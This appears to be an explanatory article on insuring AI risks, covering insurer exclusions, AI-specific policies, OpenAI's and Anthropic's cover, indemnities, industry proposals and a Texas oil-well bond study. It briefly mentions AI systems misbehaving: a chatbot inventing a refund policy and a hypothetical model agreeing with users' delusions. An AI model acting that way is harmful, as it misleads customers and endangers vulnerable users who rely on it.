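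AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley have drafted their own exclusions for AI claims and asked American regulators for permission to use them, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims will probably increase, but it said in November 2025 that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Berkley's proposed exclusion is the broadest. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that incorporate it, according to Futurism. Read literally, that could leave a dentist without cover because her appointment software has an AI feature.

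Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI from their policies may not do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal in July 2026, had seen more and more insurers file to use the three ISO forms, but Insurance News describes the 2026 renewals as the first real indication of how widely insurers would use them. No public figures yet show how many businesses have lost cover.

When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the customer bears them, which gives a solvent company more reason to take care. The exclusion does nothing for safety if the customer is a small integrator that could not have paid anyway. It also removes the insurer's reason to inspect, and it makes the rules for dividing a judgment among defendants more important, because more of them will be unable to pay their share.

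### What do the new AI policies require?

A smaller group of insurers sells policies that cover AI explicitly. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering one through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first tests the customer's AI system, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than Armilla expected from the tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines cover of up to $50 million with audits against its own safety standard for AI agents.

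Testing before a sale helps the insurer set a premium, and testing again during the policy can catch a system that has become worse. But a policy that pays out when performance falls doesn't cover a system that was dangerous from the beginning and performed as badly as expected.

Trout and colleagues say that policy limits across this market are in the tens of millions of dollars, and that insurers also control their exposure by excluding events such as large outages at model suppliers. They recommend excluding losses from upstream model failures more generally, at least for now. That is sensible for the insurer, but faults in the model are the risk a deployer can do least about. A dental practice could buy AI cover and still find that it excludes harm from a bad model update. The insurer would also need detailed logs to prove that the model, and not the integrator's instructions, had caused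 the harm. Without them, the customer and its insurer may end up in court against each other.

### How much cover do OpenAI and Anthropic have?

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. According to PYMNTS, another of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was "significantly lower", and all the sources agreed that the cover would not be enough for the claims OpenAI might face. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* compares the cover with roughly $60 billion of investor money. On those figures, the cover was at most 0.5% of the investor money.

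OpenAI was considering setting aside some of that money to pay claims, perhaps in a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to a report that Insurance Journal carried and Reuters could not immediately verify. A developer with a captive still pays for its own accidents, so it has the same safety incentives as an uninsured one, and no outside insurer checks its tests. Victims could benefit if the developer could not withdraw the money, since it would still be there after a bankruptcy or a deal like Google's with Character.AI.

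Investors would bear these costs without being liable to anyone, and their later investments might pay for earlier accidents.

Anthropic has disclosed more, because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. The settlement equals about 9% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, which *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts at $16.3 billion. Anthropic could absorb that cost, and copyright claims are little evidence of what its insurers would pay for a death.

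Anthropic warns in a filing that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the worst harms. Companies have to list serious risks in such filings, but brokers and insurers describe similar limits. If coverage is that limited, neither the developer's insurance nor its premiums would do much to encourage precautions against a catastrophe.

### When every defendant has an insurer

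Adding defendants adds insurance policies, and their terms may conflict. One company can hold two policies that cover the same accident. Suppose the dental practice has to pay the entire $600,000 judgment and has a general policy with a $1 million limit and a professional policy with a $2 million limit. Under the terms of each, the insurer pays only after other insurance has run out. American courts usually ignore such clauses when they conflict, and often divide the loss in proportion to the limits. The general policy's insurer would then owe $200,000 and the professional policy's insurer $400,000. If one insurer had paid the full judgment, it could sue the other for contribution.

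Insurers of different defendants can also end up in court against each other. An insurer that pays for the practice normally takes over the practice's right to recover the money from the integrator and the developer, whose own insurers pay for their defence. This can help safety, because an insurer with hundreds of similar claims can afford to trace them to a fault in the model, which one dentist could not do. However, many commercial contracts waive this right of recovery, so the developer may never have to pay.

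Indemnities can move a loss to an insurer that never expected it. In the earlier example, a practice with $250,000 of assets had promised to cover both of its suppliers. If its insurer covers that promise, the insurer pays the whole $600,000. If the policy excludes generative AI, the practice pays $250,000 and the integrator pays the other $350,000. Whether the integrator has to pay therefore depends on a clause in the dentist's policy that probably neither supplier has read. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses indemnities with no cap, which move risk in the other direction, toward the developer. Where such a promise covers harm caused by the model, the loss stays with the company that can retrain it.

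When several insurers split a loss, each also has less reason to inspect, just as defendants who split a loss each have less reason to take care. Large building projects sometimes avoid this problem with a single policy that covers every contractor on the site. An integrator and its developer could perhaps share a policy for a single AI product, though a developer with thousands of customers would find this difficult for all but the largest of them.

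### Proposals in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, if they cooperate. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells such cover, and many of the others work for insurers and brokers, so they have a commercial interest in a large market. Their proposals are still useful because they deal with the problem of checking.

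Instead of relying on claims history, insurers would base prices partly on tests of how a system behaves, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. They would charge according to how much a customer uses AI, using data from model developers and cloud hosts, and would make payment depend on continuing to meet an agreed safety standard. A shared database would collect incidents and near misses from the whole industry. Developers and hosts would therefore help monitor their customers, but a host that studied its customers' systems for an insurer might gain the knowledge that makes it liable for aiding and abetting.

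Their evidence on whether AI is becoming easier to insure is mixed. They estimate that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm. The largest losses have also grown, from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths, and a few very large claims can matter more to an insurer than a fall in the average rate of incidents.

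Trout and colleagues' most important warning for safety is about secrecy. They cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damning information to protect them from lawsuits, and they doubt that anyone will ever persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. Suppose a laboratory finds that its model agrees with users' delusions. The insurers of every company using the model would want to know, but the laboratory's own insurer may prefer to keep the finding from claimants' lawyers. They conclude that only government can correct this, through compulsory disclosure or changes to liability law, and they want governments to require reports of severe incidents.

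For the largest risks, the report proposes a model from the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. An insurer they jointly owned supported this by giving discounts for good results. Serious incidents then became much rarer. A similar mutual for leading AI developers would give each of them a financial reason to examine its rivals' safety work, which they have the expertise to judge. But they might be reluctant to share that work because, unlike power stations, they compete on secrets. The report predicts that private insurers will provide only limited cover for disasters below about $50 billion and almost none above it, where governments would have to step in.

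### What happened when Texas required a bond

The closest test of compulsory cover comes from oil and gas. Producers are supposed to plug wells that run dry, because open wells can leak into groundwater, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to plug them. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened after Texas began in the early 2000s to require all producers to post a bond. Before then, many could pay a small fee instead.

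Most producers could meet the requirement by buying a bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer did not clean up. A producer with up to 10 wells needed $25,000 of cover, one with 11 to 99 wells $50,000, and one with 100 or more $250,000. Boomhower used state records to track which producers left, how much the others produced, and how their environmental results changed once the rule applied to them.

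About 6% of producers left the market at once. They were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of those that stayed, oil production fell by about 4% on average. Much of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Production stopped at some wells that had been worthwhile only because someone else might pay for the damage. Environmental results improved sharply, including those linked to groundwater contamination.

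The rule therefore worked partly by changing who was in the business. That answers the common doubt that compulsory cover pays victims but doesn't change how anyone behaves. A bond also prevents moral hazard better than ordinary insurance, because an insurer that pays out on a bond can recover the money from the producer, so a producer with any assets left still has something to lose.

### Should AI companies have to buy cover?

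The Texas result applies best to small integrators and deployers with risky uses, such as therapy chatbot companies. Like small oil producers, they can earn money for a few years and disappear before the claims arrive. Even modest bonds made a difference in Texas. Requiring coverage well below the worst possible harm might likewise push out the least careful companies, even if it did not fully compensate every victim.

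An insurance requirement would do much less to influence the largest AI developers. OpenAI already risks losing its own money, so requiring it to hold $300 million of cover would add little pressure, and the harm from a leading model could exceed all available insurance. Oil and gas wells are easier to insure because the cost of plugging one is fairly predictable, an inspector can check whether it has been plugged, and unrelated wells do not all fail at once.

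Many professional policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a bankrupt company's policy may have ended by the time its users sue. A compulsory policy would have to cover claims made after it ends. It would also have to keep the company's legal costs outside the limit on payouts, or those costs might use up the money before the first judgment.

The strongest objection is that compulsory cover would shut out small developers. Some of them should leave the market, because if a company cannot pay a premium that reflects the harm it is likely to cause, its customers and bystanders are subsidising it. But premiums also include costs unrelated to risk. Suppose the law requires $5 million of cover, a careful start-up has a 0.2% chance a year of a claim that large, and the insurer spends $50,000 on testing its product. The premium would have to cover $10,000 for the risk and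 $50,000 for the testing. That $60,000 is a fifth of revenue for a company with $300,000 a year, but only 0.2% for one with $30 million.

Cheaper standard tests would help, and lawmakers could require cover only for uses that can seriously injure people. Timing is a harder problem, because many insurers are now asking for permission to exclude AI altogether, whereas Texas oil producers could buy bonds from companies that already sold them. If cover became compulsory now, a careful start-up could lose the right to operate because no insurer wanted to learn about its product. A law could let companies deposit money or provide a bank guarantee instead, as oil producers can, but a start-up with little money would find that no easier than getting insurance.

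Forcing out small developers could also make AI harder to insure. In Texas, safety improved when production moved to larger companies with better records. If businesses that now use many small models switched to the three largest suppliers, each model might be safer than the ones it replaced, but a single fault would affect more people.
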